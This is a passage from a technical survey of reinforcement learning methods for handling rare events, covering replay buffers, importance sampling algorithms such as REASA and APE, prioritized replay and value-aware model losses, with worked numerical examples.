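The usual bound penalizes every wrong state prediction as if the reward there were wrong by the largest possible amount. Talvitie's bound ignores the state and compares only the rewards, so an explosion drawn incorrectly adds no penalty if the reward model gives it the correct reward of 20. Talvitie proves this bound is at least as tight as the usual one. The proofs assume a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the state, for example at random.

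To train the reward model, the agent runs the real game and the learned model in parallel and pairs each model state with the real reward from the same step. Talvitie compared this method with a reward model trained only on real states and with the game's exact reward rules. Before each move, the planner simulated 50 random 20-step sequences for every possible action, and results were averaged over 50 trials. When the model's view was too small to represent explosions, the agent failed completely with the exact rules, even with a dynamics model trained to correct for its own errors. It did poorly with the reward model trained on real states. With the parallel training and the same dynamics model, it played about as well as with a perfect model.

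This method could compensate for a missing rare outcome. Suppose the model never predicts the prize in the running example, but the agent's data contain prizes at the true rate. The training data would then pair the model's ordinary end state with a real reward of 100 once in 100 times and 0 otherwise, and a reward model trained with squared error would learn the correct average of 1. Minimising the bound directly would not work, because the bound uses absolute error, which is minimised by predicting the median, 0. The agent would also need to keep pulling the lever to collect these data. In Talvitie's experiments, part of the data came from the optimal policy, so the agent could not miss the rewards by avoiding them.

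### Forgetting rare disasters

An agent can forget what it learned about a rare event because it now avoids that event. Suppose a robot falls off a cliff 500 times in its first 100,000 steps and then learns to stay away. Its replay buffer holds the latest million transitions. When the buffer first fills, at step 1 million, it still holds all 500 falls, and about one in eight training batches of 256 transitions contains a fall. By step 1.1 million, the buffer has overwritten them all.

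A model refitted to this buffer will assign zero probability to falling wherever the robot still has data. A neural value function also shares its parameters between states, so training on the safe ground nearby can raise the values at the edge. An ensemble trained on the same buffer may not reveal the error, since the same falls are missing from every member's training data. The robot avoids the cliff because of its value estimates, so once they have drifted far enough, it will approach the cliff again.

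The next fall is then one transition in a million and appears in only about one batch in 3,900. The robot may have to fall many times before its estimates recover. It then avoids the cliff, and the cycle can start again. The problem is worst for the most competent agents, because a robot that kept falling regularly would not forget.

The designer can prevent the loss by storing disasters in a separate buffer, much as Kaushik and colleagues did with rewarded trajectories. But if the agent draws from this buffer too often, it will overestimate the probability of a disaster unless it corrects for the oversampling.

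### Learning from actions the agent did not take

An agent could also correct an underestimate without trying the action, if it could predict the result well enough. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language-model agent this way on text-based household chores in ALFWorld and school science tasks in ScienceWorld. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise.

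WM-PPO extends PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function called the critic. At each step, the policy proposes four actions and executes the first. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct proposal, and the critic estimates the probability of success from that observation. Training then makes the action with the highest estimate more likely, even if the agent did not execute it.

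The critic's preferences can be wrong, so Gao and colleagues test some of them. They replay part of an episode, take a different action and play on to the end. If the preferred actions led to better results, similar preferences get more weight in later training. With about the same amount of real experience, WM-PPO completed 87.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and PPO 63.5%. On ScienceWorld, WM-PPO completed 52.9% and PPO 39.3%. All four figures are averages over three runs.

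In a preliminary test on ALFWorld, the world model's predictions were exactly right for 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects. On ScienceWorld, Gao and colleagues also compared a world model that they updated throughout training with one that they never updated:

| World model | Exact predictions, early and late in training | Episode endings foreseen, early and late |
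|---|---|---|
| Updated | 84%, 85% | 74%, 75% |
| Never updated | 81%, 68% | 51%, 49% |

The fixed model got worse because the changing policy took the agent into situations that the model's training data did not cover. The agent with the fixed model succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in its single run, while an otherwise identical agent with an updated model averaged 47.2%.

Episode endings are the closest these results come to a rare event, because each episode has at most one. Even the updated model missed a quarter of them and did not improve with training. If the agent makes a mistake that ends the task and the model misses the ending, the critic values the predicted state as if the agent could still succeed.

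These accuracy figures cover only executed actions, but the method also depends on predictions for actions the agent did not execute. The replayed episodes give some evidence about those predictions. Late in training on ScienceWorld, when the two actions had different real outcomes, the preference was right in 95% of cases where the model predicted that one action would end the episode, and in 62% of cases where it predicted that the episode would continue after either action.

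WM-PPO would still undervalue a rare prize. The world model produces a single prediction by choosing the most likely text at each point, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not represent uncertainty about the outcome. In the running example, the model would predict no prize every time, even if it correctly gave the prize a probability of 0.01. Sampling from the model's probabilities would remove this bias, but the prize would then appear in only about one prediction in 100.

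## Sampling rare events more often and correcting for it

An agent learns slowly about an outcome that appears once in 100 samples, whether the samples come from the world or from a model. A designer with a simulator can make the outcome happen more often, and an agent with a replay buffer can draw its stored examples of it more often. Either change distorts the learned probability unless the agent corrects for it.

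### Importance weights in the running example

Suppose prizes make up 1% of the agent's buffer, which is their true rate, and the agent draws each prize ten times as often as each zero. Prizes then make up 9.2% of its batches, the same share as in the records of an agent that stores every prize but only a tenth of its zeros. Without a correction, the agent learns a value of 9.2 instead of the true value of 1.

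To correct for oversampling, the agent multiplies each target by an importance weight, which is the sample's true probability divided by the probability with which the agent drew it. Suppose a prize of 100 has a true probability of 0.01 but makes up half of the draws, and the rest are zeros. The weight is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for a prize and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for a zero, so the weighted target is 2 half the time and 0 the other half. Its mean is still 1, but its variance falls from 99 to 1, so the agent needs 100 samples instead of 9,900 to estimate the value to within 10%.

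It might seem best to sample nothing but prizes, but this is only true if the other outcome pays nothing. The table also shows a version in which the ordinary outcome pays 1, so that the state is worth 1.99:

| Share of prizes in the samples | Weight of a prize | Weight of the ordinary outcome | Variance if the ordinary reward is 0 | Variance if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (natural) | 1 | 1 | 99 | 97 |
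| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 99 | 0.01 | 95 |

In the last row, the ordinary outcome appears only once in 100 samples, with a weight of 99, so the variance is almost as high as without any resampling. Frank warns in his thesis that if the simulator produces the rare event too often, there will be too few normal samples for the estimate.

### How REASA finds the sampling rate

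The best rate gives the rare event a share of the samples equal to its share of the state's value. For positive rewards, Frank and colleagues write it as

ε*(s) = ε(s) × [average of r + γV(s′) over rare outcomes] / V(s)

When the ordinary reward is 1, this is 0.01 × 100/1.99, or 0.503. The formula contains V(s), which the agent is trying to learn, so their algorithm REASA estimates the value and the sampling rate together:

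1. The simulator starts with an event rate ε̂(s) of 0.5 in every state.
2. At each step, the agent picks an action from its policy, and the simulator triggers the event with probability ε̂(s).
3. The agent computes the weight w, which is ε/ε̂ if the event happened and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) if it didn't.
4. It updates the value: V(s) ← V(s) + α[w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]. The full algorithm also passes part of each correction back to recently visited states.
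5. It keeps two running averages, T(s) and U(s). T averages ε(r + γV(s′)) over the steps with an event, and U averages (1 − ε)(r + γV(s′)) over the others.
6. It sets ε̂(s) to |T|/(|T| + |U|), but never below a small constant δ or above 1 − δ.

After the first simulated prize in the running example, T is 1 and U is 0, so the rate goes straight to its upper limit. With δ = 0.05, the variance of the weighted target drops to about 0.05.

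The last step uses absolute values because a rare outcome can have a negative target. Suppose a machine earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01. The best rate for sampling the loss is then 0.34, which reduces the variance from 26 to 2. The variance can't reach zero because the two weighted targets have opposite signs.

Frank and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that the environment has no separate regions where the agent could get permanently stuck. The sampling rate also converges to ε* wherever ε* lies between the two limits. For value functions that are linear in a set of features, they use a single rate for all states and prove that the estimates converge to the same values as in ordinary TD learning.

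### Random chains and a telephone network

Frank and colleagues first tested REASA on random Markov chains with ten ordinary states and one rare state. The rare event had a probability of 0.001 per step and a mean reward of 10,000, while ordinary rewards averaged about 1. The simulator should trigger the event on roughly 27% of steps, according to the formula.

They compared REASA with ordinary TD learning and with ASA, an earlier algorithm that can change every transition probability but has to know them all. They gave TD learning 2,300 transitions for each one the other two received, so that it would be likely to see a rare event at all. Over 70 runs, REASA and ASA were nearly indistinguishable, and both were more accurate than TD learning despite having far less data. REASA therefore lost almost no accuracy by controlling only the event rate.

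The second test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The policy builds a tree of nine links, so any broken link cuts some cities off, and undelivered traffic carries a heavy penalty. Each link fails about once in four years and stays down for about 12 hours. Under REASA, the daily failure probability for the whole network settled at 0.155, equivalent to each link failing every 54 days. REASA's value estimate converged quickly, while TD learning fluctuated widely and reached the same value only on longer runs. Each episode simulated ten years with a routing calculation for every day, so faster convergence saved a lot of computation.

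These tests measure how well REASA evaluates a fixed policy. Frank also used the approach to search for better policies for the network, but reports in his thesis that it did not outperform the standard method.

### Why the true rate must come from outside

REASA needs a simulator with an adjustable event rate, and it needs the true rate ε to compute the weights. Suppose the designer of the running example believes that the prize has a probability of 0.02. At a sampling rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.04 and 1.96, and the agent learns a value of

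0.5 × 0.04 × 100 + 0.5 × 1.96 × 0 = 2

A twofold error in the assumed rate causes a twofold error in the value, however many prizes the agent simulates. The low variance of the targets makes the wrong value look reliable. The variance is 4 here, compared with 196 if the agent sampled prizes at the assumed rate of 0.02.

Importance sampling thus removes outcome randomness, but not model uncertainty about the rate. An agent can learn from the simulator what reward the event gives and what to do afterwards, but after fifty real visits without a prize, it can still infer only that the rate is probably below 0.058. Frank and colleagues suggest taking the rate from a known failure process, and expect learning it from data to be difficult in practice.

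Their network test shows how easy it is to get such a rate wrong. They give the daily probability that at least one of the nine links fails as 0.00896, but if each link fails with probability 1/1,460, the result is 0.0061. The larger figure requires a probability of 1/1,000 per link. If the weights had used the larger rate and the simulation the smaller, REASA would have overstated the losses from failures by almost half. Since TD learning uses no weights and reached the same value as REASA, the experiment probably used one rate throughout.

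### Choosing actions as well as evaluating them

*FIRE* extends REASA to Q-learning, so that the agent can improve its policy while it learns. An operator runs each mobile user's service on a nearby server and can pay to keep a backup on another. Servers fail with probability 0.01 per step. The TD error becomes

w[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b)] − Q(s,a)

where b ranges over the next actions. With nine servers there are 360 states and 90 actions, or 32,400 pairs, so the algorithm estimates one failure rate per state instead of one per pair. This works because failures do not depend on the action.

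In simulations, the resulting policy kept backups on a different server from the main service. It cost more than ordinary Q-learning while all servers worked, but much less during failures and less on average. Ordinary Q-learning ended up with a uniform or random policy and kept moving services for no reason.

Target variance probably explains much of this. With three servers, the penalty is 4,000 for a failure without a usable backup and between 2 and 10 for ordinary delays. At the natural failure rate, failures alone give the target a standard deviation of about 400. With the constant learning rate of 0.05 reported for the importance-sampling agent, the Q-values would keep fluctuating by about 64, far more than the differences between ordinary actions. A shrinking learning rate would also reduce this noise, so the comparison may overstate the need for importance sampling.

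*FIRE* also claims to prove that the Q-values converge to the optimum, but one step needs repair. To show that the values stay bounded, the proof subtracts an average taken at the raised failure rate without the weights. The remaining noise then doesn't average to zero, which it must for the argument to hold. Taking the average at the true failure rate would fix the problem.

### Learning which disturbances to sample

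Many failures have no single switch that a simulator could turn up. A car crash may need a series of slightly unusual movements by another driver. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* treats the environment as an adversary that chooses these movements, and learns a sampling distribution for them. The value v of a state is again the probability of the event, here a crash. The method, called APE, makes each disturbance more or less likely according to

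new probability ∝ true probability × [r + v(s′)] / v(s)

so it favours disturbances that make a crash more likely. It learns v from weighted TD targets as it goes. This is REASA's rule applied to every disturbance separately, and it requires the true distribution of the disturbances, though not the physics that turns them into a next state.

In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004, APE's estimate settled after 8,884 steps, compared with 78,300 for plain Monte Carlo simulation. In a harder test, a car turned left across the path of another, with a true crash probability of 1.70 in a million. Monte Carlo would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of producing at least one crash. APE's learned driver caused a crash in 75% of cases, and its estimate settled within about 1,000 episodes.

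The accuracy was less impressive. Over five runs, the estimates averaged 2.78 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.88. Their root-mean-square error was 3.07 in a million, larger than the 1.70 for Monte Carlo, which sampled no crashes and so gave an estimate of zero. A method can therefore get a better error score despite learning nothing about the event. Still, for a safety test, an estimate of the right order of magnitude is much more useful than zero.

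### Routes that the sampler never proposes

One method sampled crashes even more often than APE in both driving tests, but estimated their probability as almost zero. The researchers suspect that it concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the others.

Suppose the prize in the running example can come by two routes, each with probability 0.005. If the sampler only ever proposes one of them, the estimated value is 0.5 instead of 1, even though every sample is weighted correctly. Giving the other route a tiny probability, such as one in a million, makes the estimate correct on average but hardly helps in practice. The route then has a weight of 5,000, and 50,000 samples have a 95% chance of missing it.

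Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, measured this problem on a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright. Random pushes make it fall, to the left or right, about twice in 100,000 trials. Corso and colleagues trained a network to propose pushes that match the true distribution of failures. Because failures are almost absent at first, training starts by counting the worst few samples as failures, then gradually raises the threshold to the real one.

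The table gives the results for pushes of continuously varying strength, with 50,000 trials per estimate and ten repetitions:

| Sampling method | Average size of the relative error | Average relative error, with sign |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 103% | +43% |
| One learned proposal | 51% | −51% |
| Two learned proposals | 10% | −4% |
| Four learned proposals | 14% | +2% |

A single proposal usually found only one direction of falling and missed about half of the failures. Its error varied by only about two percentage points across the ten repetitions, so a designer who judged the estimate by this spread would be very confident in a failure rate about half the true one.

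When Corso and colleagues use several proposals, they assign each sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it and train each proposal only on its own samples. With two proposals, one specialised in falls to the left and the other in falls to the right. Each sample's weight is its true probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals, which reduces the variance further. Adding the natural distribution as another proposal, a common safeguard against very large weights, didn't help, probably because it almost never produced a failure.

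The improvement from 51% to 10% is convincing, but the differences between the best methods are not. Corso and colleagues estimated the true failure rate from five million ordinary trials, which would contain only about 100 failures, so their reference value has a relative standard error of about 10%. Early experiments also failed when the disturbances had many dimensions. A designer who doesn't already know the ways a system can fail has no obvious way to choose the number of proposals.

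All these methods also depend on the assumed probabilities of the disturbances, and errors in those probabilities can compound. If a fall takes three strong pushes, and strong pushes are twice as common as the designer assumed, the estimated failure rate is too low by a factor of eight.

### Weights that multiply along a path

When an event takes many steps, compounding also affects the weights, because a trajectory's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If each of 50 steps independently has a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the product has a mean of 1 but a variance of about 70,000.

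Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, avoid the product in a problem about queues. Jobs pass through two servers in turn, and the task is to estimate how often at least 20 jobs are in the system, which is 1.5 times in a trillion. They simulate a busier version of the system and weight each state by a single ratio, its long-run frequency in the original system divided by its frequency in the busier one. They don't know this ratio, so a neural network learns it from the simulated transitions. The training condition is that

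w(x) × P(x′|x)/Q(x′|x) − w(x′)

must average to zero, even after multiplication by any function of x′. P and Q are the transition probabilities of the original and busier systems, and w is the ratio.

With 100,000 simulated steps, the typical error was 45% to 47% of the true probability, depending on the busier system used. The standard method, which multiplies weights along the path, had an error of 324%. Using the exact ratio instead of the learned one gave errors of 17% to 26%.

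The result depends on which functions are used to test the training condition. Zhao and Chen found that the network did not learn the correct ratio with any set that left out linear functions, and that linear functions alone gave an error of 568%. They could discover this because these queues have an exact formula for the answer. Without such a formula, a designer would find it much harder to notice that the ratio was wrong.

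### Prioritized replay

An agent without a simulator can still choose which stored transitions to train on. The oversampling of rewarded sequences in RoboDesk and the two buffers of Kaushik and colleagues use fixed rules for this. Prioritized experience replay, a method by Schaul and colleagues, instead uses the TD error. As *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* sets out, the agent draws transition i with probability

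P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α, with pᵢ = |TD error| + a small constant

Here α sets how strongly the priorities count, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. The agent then multiplies each update by a weight proportional to

(N × P(i))^(−β)

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With β = 1 the correction is complete, and with a smaller β it is partial.

Prioritized replay can make a network train more often on a rare prize, such as one that occurs in a single transition in a buffer of 100,000. If that transition has a TD error of 100 and the other errors average 0.01, then with α = 1 it makes up about 9% of all draws. That is about 23 draws in each batch of 256, compared with about one every 390 batches under uniform sampling.

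Suppose a buffer holds 99 zeros and one prize, all from the state in the running example. At the correct estimate of 1, each zero has an error of −1 and the prize has an error of +99, so the prize makes up half of all draws. With the full correction, the TD error multiplied by its weight is always +1.98 or −1.98, instead of +99 or −1. The estimate stays near 1 and the updates are much less erratic.

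Without the full correction, the estimate moves away from 1. If p is the share of prizes in the buffer and α = 1, the estimate v settles where upward and downward updates balance:

p × (100 − v)^(2 − β) = (1 − p) × v^(2 − β)

| Correction β | Estimated value (true value: 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

Without any correction, the agent is about as wrong as it was with the tenfold replay at the start of this section. Half a correction still leaves the value more than four times too high. If the rare event is a disaster, the value is too low instead, and the agent becomes too pessimistic.

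The bias can also be seen as a change of loss. On average, drawing transition i with probability P(i) gives the same update as drawing uniformly and multiplying each transition's loss by N × P(i), though the individual updates vary by a different amount. Squared error with priorities proportional to the absolute error therefore acts like uniform sampling with the cubed absolute error, and a partial correction lowers the exponent to 3 − β. Only an exponent of 2 leads to the mean, and a higher one gives extreme outcomes more influence.

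Even the full correction only restores the frequencies in the buffer, which may themselves be wrong.

### Prioritizing by model uncertainty

In a random environment, TD errors don't disappear when the agent has learned the correct value. In the running example, the average size of the error at the correct estimate is still 1.98. If another state always gives the same reward and the agent's estimate for it is off by 0.5, the agent would replay transitions from the first state about four times as often, even though only the estimate for the second state is still wrong. It would replay a stored prize 198 times as often as a transition from the second state.

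*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* therefore bases the priority on how much a transition could teach the agent. The paper asks the reader to imagine two distributions with the same mean but different variances. If the agent is equally unsure of both means, it learns more from a sample of the less noisy one. The priority accordingly depends on the model uncertainty divided by the outcome variance. For a Gaussian outcome with known variance, the information about the mean in one sample is

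½ ln(1 + model uncertainty / outcome variance)

After one prize in 50 visits, the state in the running example has a model uncertainty of 3.9 and an outcome variance of 192, which gives 0.01. A state with the same model uncertainty but an outcome variance of 1 gets 0.8, about 80 times as much.

Disagreement between ensemble members has the further advantage of depending only on the state and action. A prize and a zero that follow the same state and action therefore get the same priority, so resampling leaves their proportions unchanged and no correction is needed. The paper's own measure adds the distance between the estimate and the target, to catch errors that all members share. If an agent computes this distance from one stored outcome, it will again favour lucky outcomes.

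The method estimates both quantities with an ensemble of networks that each predict a set of quantiles of the return. This can fail for rare outcomes. With m quantiles, the highest is at 1 − 1/(2m). In the running example, 99% of returns are 0, so a perfectly trained network with 40 quantiles, the highest at 0.9875, would correctly predict 0 for every quantile. Its average and its outcome variance would then both be 0. With 200 quantiles, the top two would be 100 and the average would be exactly 1.

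On 57 Atari games, the method significantly outperformed agents that used prioritized replay, quantile networks and ensembles. Further tests separated the effect of the new priorities from that of adding an ensemble, which makes the result more convincing. But higher Atari scores do not show that the agent values rare, random rewards correctly.

*Query The Agent* (2022) also replaces the TD error with estimated model uncertainty, for agents that must reach a given goal. It combines this with hindsight replay, which sometimes replaces a stored transition's goal with a goal reached later in the same trajectory and recomputes the reward. Failed attempts then supply examples of success, which helps when success is rare because the agent lacks skill.

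When success depends on luck, hindsight replay selects samples by their outcome. Suppose a lever opens one of 100 doors at random, and the agent wants a particular one. If the agent replaces the goal in half of its samples with the door that actually opened, the lever appears to open the desired door 50.5% of the time instead of 1%. *Query The Agent* uses importance weights that correct for the priorities but not for the changed goals.

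## Training the model on what matters for value

Resampling changes how often a model trains on a rare event. A designer can also change the training loss so that errors about outcomes that affect value count more than errors about irrelevant ones.

### Likelihood and value compared

Suppose a model gives the prize in the running example a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. With unlimited data, its average negative log-likelihood exceeds the lowest possible value by

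0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

nats, the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits. The estimated value falls from 1 to 0.1, so an error that barely affects the loss removes 90% of the value. In contrast, the harmless error about the robot's two doors (0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.5 each) adds 0.22 nats, 16 times as much.

A model with enough capacity would correct both errors, but a smaller one may be able to correct only one. Suppose a model must use a single number q for both the probability of the prize and the probability that a light flashes in another state. The agent visits that other state nine times as often, and the light never flashes and has no effect on rewards. The likelihood is highest when q equals the average frequency, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, however much data the agent collects. Setting q = 0.01 would make the value exactly right, and the error about the light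 would be harmless. But likelihood training would not produce this setting, because its loss would be 0.0090 nats above that of a perfect model, compared with 0.0023 for q = 0.001.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the most likely model in a restricted class can give wrong values even when another model in the class gives the right ones. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), world models that learn to reconstruct images can have this problem whenever the images contain a lot of detail unrelated to reward.

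### Value-aware model learning

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training on likelihood is "an overkill" because it ignores what the agent will use the model for. Their alternative, value-aware model learning, penalises errors in the expected value of the next state. For a known value function V, the loss is

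L = average of { Σₛ′ [p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)] × V(s′) }²

over the states and actions in the data. Apart from its sign and the discount factor, the sum is the local error from the value-error identity. If we treat the prize as a state worth 100, the loss for predicting 0.001 instead of 0.01 is (0.009 × 100)² = 0.81. The loss for the two doors is 0.

A good likelihood also limits the value error, but only loosely. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, gives the bounds

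error in expected value ≤ (sum of absolute probability errors) × (largest value) ≤ √(2 × excess loss in nats) × (largest value)

For the prize, these three quantities are 0.9, 1.8 and 16.8. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in this way, the designer would have to bring the loss within 0.0000005 nats of its minimum.

The value-aware loss needs a value function, but the agent doesn't know the true one, so the 2017 method uses the function in a chosen class that makes the loss largest. This can give weight to a rare state whose value the agent hasn't learned, but the result depends heavily on the class. If the class includes every function with values between 0 and 100, the loss for the doors is largest when one corridor has a value of 100 and the other 0. That loss is (0.3 × 100)² = 900, while the loss for the prize is still 0.81. Training with such a broad class therefore gives the rare prize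 even less weight than training by likelihood does.

A narrower class of value functions can avoid this. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the functions in the class can't change faster than a fixed rate between neighbouring states, minimising the value-aware loss is equivalent to minimising the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a suitable measure of distance between states weights each model error by its effect on value. If the prize is 100 units from the ordinary end state and the two corridors are close together, the loss again gives the most weight to errors about the prize. But to choose such distances, the designer has to know which states are valuable.

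### Value equivalence and MuZero

Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and value functions. If the set includes all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. Smaller sets allow many models, so the agent can choose a simple one. With 100 states and 4 actions, the space of possible transition probabilities has 39,600 dimensions. If the updates must be correct for ten independent value functions and enough policies to cover every action, the models that qualify can still span up to 36,000 dimensions, according to Grimm and colleagues' bound.

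They argue that this principle explains the success of several agents that never learn to predict observations, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero trains its model to predict quantities such as rewards and values. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the same principle to reaching goals with imperfect world models, treating two predicted states as equivalent if they have the same value for the goal.

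A value-equivalent model doesn't need to contain the rare event. In the running example, it could always predict an invented state worth 1. This gives the correct average, which is enough to maximise expected reward. But if the designer raised the prize to 200, the agent would have to relearn the value of the invented state, whereas with the true model it would only need the new reward. The model also leaves out the risk, which a risk-averse agent would need to take into account.

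*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, even in a random environment, there is a deterministic model whose predicted next state has the same value as the expected value of the true next state. The proof assumes that the states form a connected continuous space and that the transition probabilities, encoder and value function are continuous. Many agents also train the predicted state to match the features of the observed one, which can make its value wrong. The model then learns to predict the average of the possible next states' features, and the value of that average is guaranteed to equal the expected value only if the value function is linear in the features, up to a constant.

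### When the value function has not learned about the prize

Iterative value-aware learning replaces the worst-case function with the agent's current value estimate. This makes the loss easier to minimise, but the method is circular because the agent often learns its values from the same model. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the unknown value function as the main difficulty with value-aware learning.

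Suppose the agent's value function gives the prize state a value of 0. The loss for underestimating the probability of the prize is then (0.009 × 0)² = 0, so this loss doesn't train the model to predict the transition. If the model leaves the transition out, imagined experience can't correct the value of the prize state either.

The iterative method can avoid this circularity if the agent knows the rewards, as Farahmand assumes. The value estimates then start from the rewards and spread backwards one step per iteration, and the agent refits the model each time. If a rare transition leads to a state two steps before the prize, that state acquires a value after two iterations, and the next fit takes the transition into account. This requires data on the path to the prize and a reward model that includes the prize.

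Training the model to match observed features can also help, despite its bias, because the model learns about transitions before their values are known. Voelcker and colleagues note that this is useful when rewards are sparse, and their humanoid agents made no real progress without it. However, this loss gives rare transitions little weight, much as a likelihood loss does.

No change of loss can recover an event that is missing from the data. After fifty zeros, a probability of 0 for the prize scores best under both likelihood and the value-aware loss. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) makes this point about world models written as computer programs. One such program was accurate to within 10⁻⁹ everywhere it was tested but captured almost none of the attainable reward, because it lacked a rule that the test never triggered. The paper recommends testing in different places instead of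 changing the loss.

### Losses that favour too much certainty

Computing a large model's expected next-state value exactly can be impractical, so agents often sample one next state from the model and compare its value with that of the observed next state. In the running example, if the model gives the prize a probability of q, the expected squared difference is

100² × [0.99q + 0.01(1 − q)] = 100 + 9,800q

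The loss is lowest at q = 0, where the model leaves out the prize and the loss is 100. The true model has a loss of 198, nearly twice as high.

Voelcker and colleagues trace the problem to the following decomposition:

expected loss = (error in expected value)² + variance under the model + variance in the environment

The model can reduce the variance of its own predictions, though not the environment's, by predicting with too much certainty. A loss that can be lowered this way is called uncalibrated, meaning that its minimum can be a wrong model even with unlimited data.

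This resembles the double-sampling problem, but it is easier to solve because the agent can draw as many samples from its model as it likes. Averaging the values of k sampled states divides the model's variance term by k. For rare events, this alone takes many samples. In the running example, the best q is still 0 with 50 samples, and with 100 it is only 0.005. Voelcker and colleagues therefore subtract the remaining variance:

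calibrated loss = (average of k sampled values − V(s′))² − (estimated variance of the sampled values)/k

With an unbiased variance estimate from at least two samples, the expected loss is lowest when the model's expected value is correct. The paper's main-text formula omits the final division by k, which the proof includes. With four samples, the expected loss from the formula as printed would be lowest at a prize probability of 0.17. Even the correct version is noisy here, because four samples from the true model are all zeros 96% of the time and then give no correction.

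MuZero's loss has a further problem because it also trains the value function. It compares the value of a state sampled from the model with a target computed from the state that actually followed. Even if the model is perfect, these can be different states. Suppose the starting state leads to a prize state worth 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise to an ordinary state worth 0. If this is the only loss, it trains the values of both states towards the same average target, so the agent values each at 1. The variance correction ensures only that the average is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend the calibrated loss for the model and an ordinary TD loss for the value function.

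They tested this on small random decision processes, with 1,000 problems per setting and models too simple to represent all the transitions. The calibrated loss reliably gave the lowest value error except when the environment was nearly deterministic, where it had no advantage. They also tested it on seven simulated humanoid and dog tasks. Calibration clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Because the simulator is deterministic, these results show that a random model can cause the problem even in a deterministic environment, but provide no evidence about rare random rewards.

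### Counterexamples to other model losses

MuZero's use of reward predictions raises a related problem. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nan Jiang, 2024) analyses a version that runs the model with the recorded actions and compares only predicted and observed rewards. In the paper's first example, the environment moves to state A or C with equal probability, and the agent then goes left or right. Left earns 1 in A and 0 in C, and right does the opposite. A wrong model always predicts a third state, B, where both actions earn 0.5.

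The true model samples the wrong state half the time, which gives it an expected squared error of 0.5. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25. Minimizing squared error therefore favors the wrong model, even with unlimited data. But the wrong model predicts a reward of 0.5 for the best policy, which earns 1.

His second example shows a different problem, in deterministic environments. A wrong model predicts a reward of 100 for going right on all H steps, when the true reward is 0, but predicts the reward correctly for every other sequence of actions. If the data come from random actions, only one trajectory in 2ᴴ reveals the mistake, or about one in a million for H = 20. A loss that ignores states can therefore leave the error in place, whereas likelihood training would reject the model after a single recorded step to the right, because the model predicts the wrong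 next state.

Jiang also examines losses on learned features. If the agent learns the features while training the model to predict them, it can reduce the loss by choosing features that are easy to predict. In the running example, even the true model has a loss of 0.056 nats because the prize is random. Features that make the prize state look like the ordinary one reduce the loss to 0, so the agent needs a separate reward loss to distinguish the two states.

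The usual squared error between predicted and observed states is justified if similar states have similar values. At the edge of a cliff, however, a one-centimetre prediction error can change the value completely. Jiang suggests that this mismatch between state error and value error, rather than the accumulation of errors over many steps, may explain why learned models often do badly.

### Correcting imagined outcomes with a classifier

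Instead of making the model accurate, an agent can correct its predictions afterwards. Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates. If the classifier gives a transition a probability D of being real, its importance weight is

D / (1 − D) = p(s′|s,a) / p̂(s′|s,a)

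This holds for an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of real and generated transitions. The agent multiplies these weights along each imagined trajectory and applies the running product to the rewards.

If the model gives the prize a probability of 0.001, each imagined prize has a weight of 10 and counts as 1,000. The average is correct, but the variance is 999, ten times that of the true model. Haghgoo and colleagues therefore train the model to reduce the variance of the weighted estimates. For returns that are never negative, the best model generates trajectories with probability

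(true probability × return) / average return

To approach this model, they multiply each trajectory's log-likelihood by its return. In the running example, the best model predicts the prize every time, and the classifier's weight of 0.01 turns each reward of 100 into 1. REASA follows the same principle, but the agent has to learn the true probability through the classifier. If the agent has seen one prize in 50 visits, an ideal classifier for those data gives a weight of 0.02, and the estimated value is 2.

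The paper's pseudocode appears to multiply by D instead of the ratio. Since D is never above 1, the agent could then never increase the weight of an underestimated prize.

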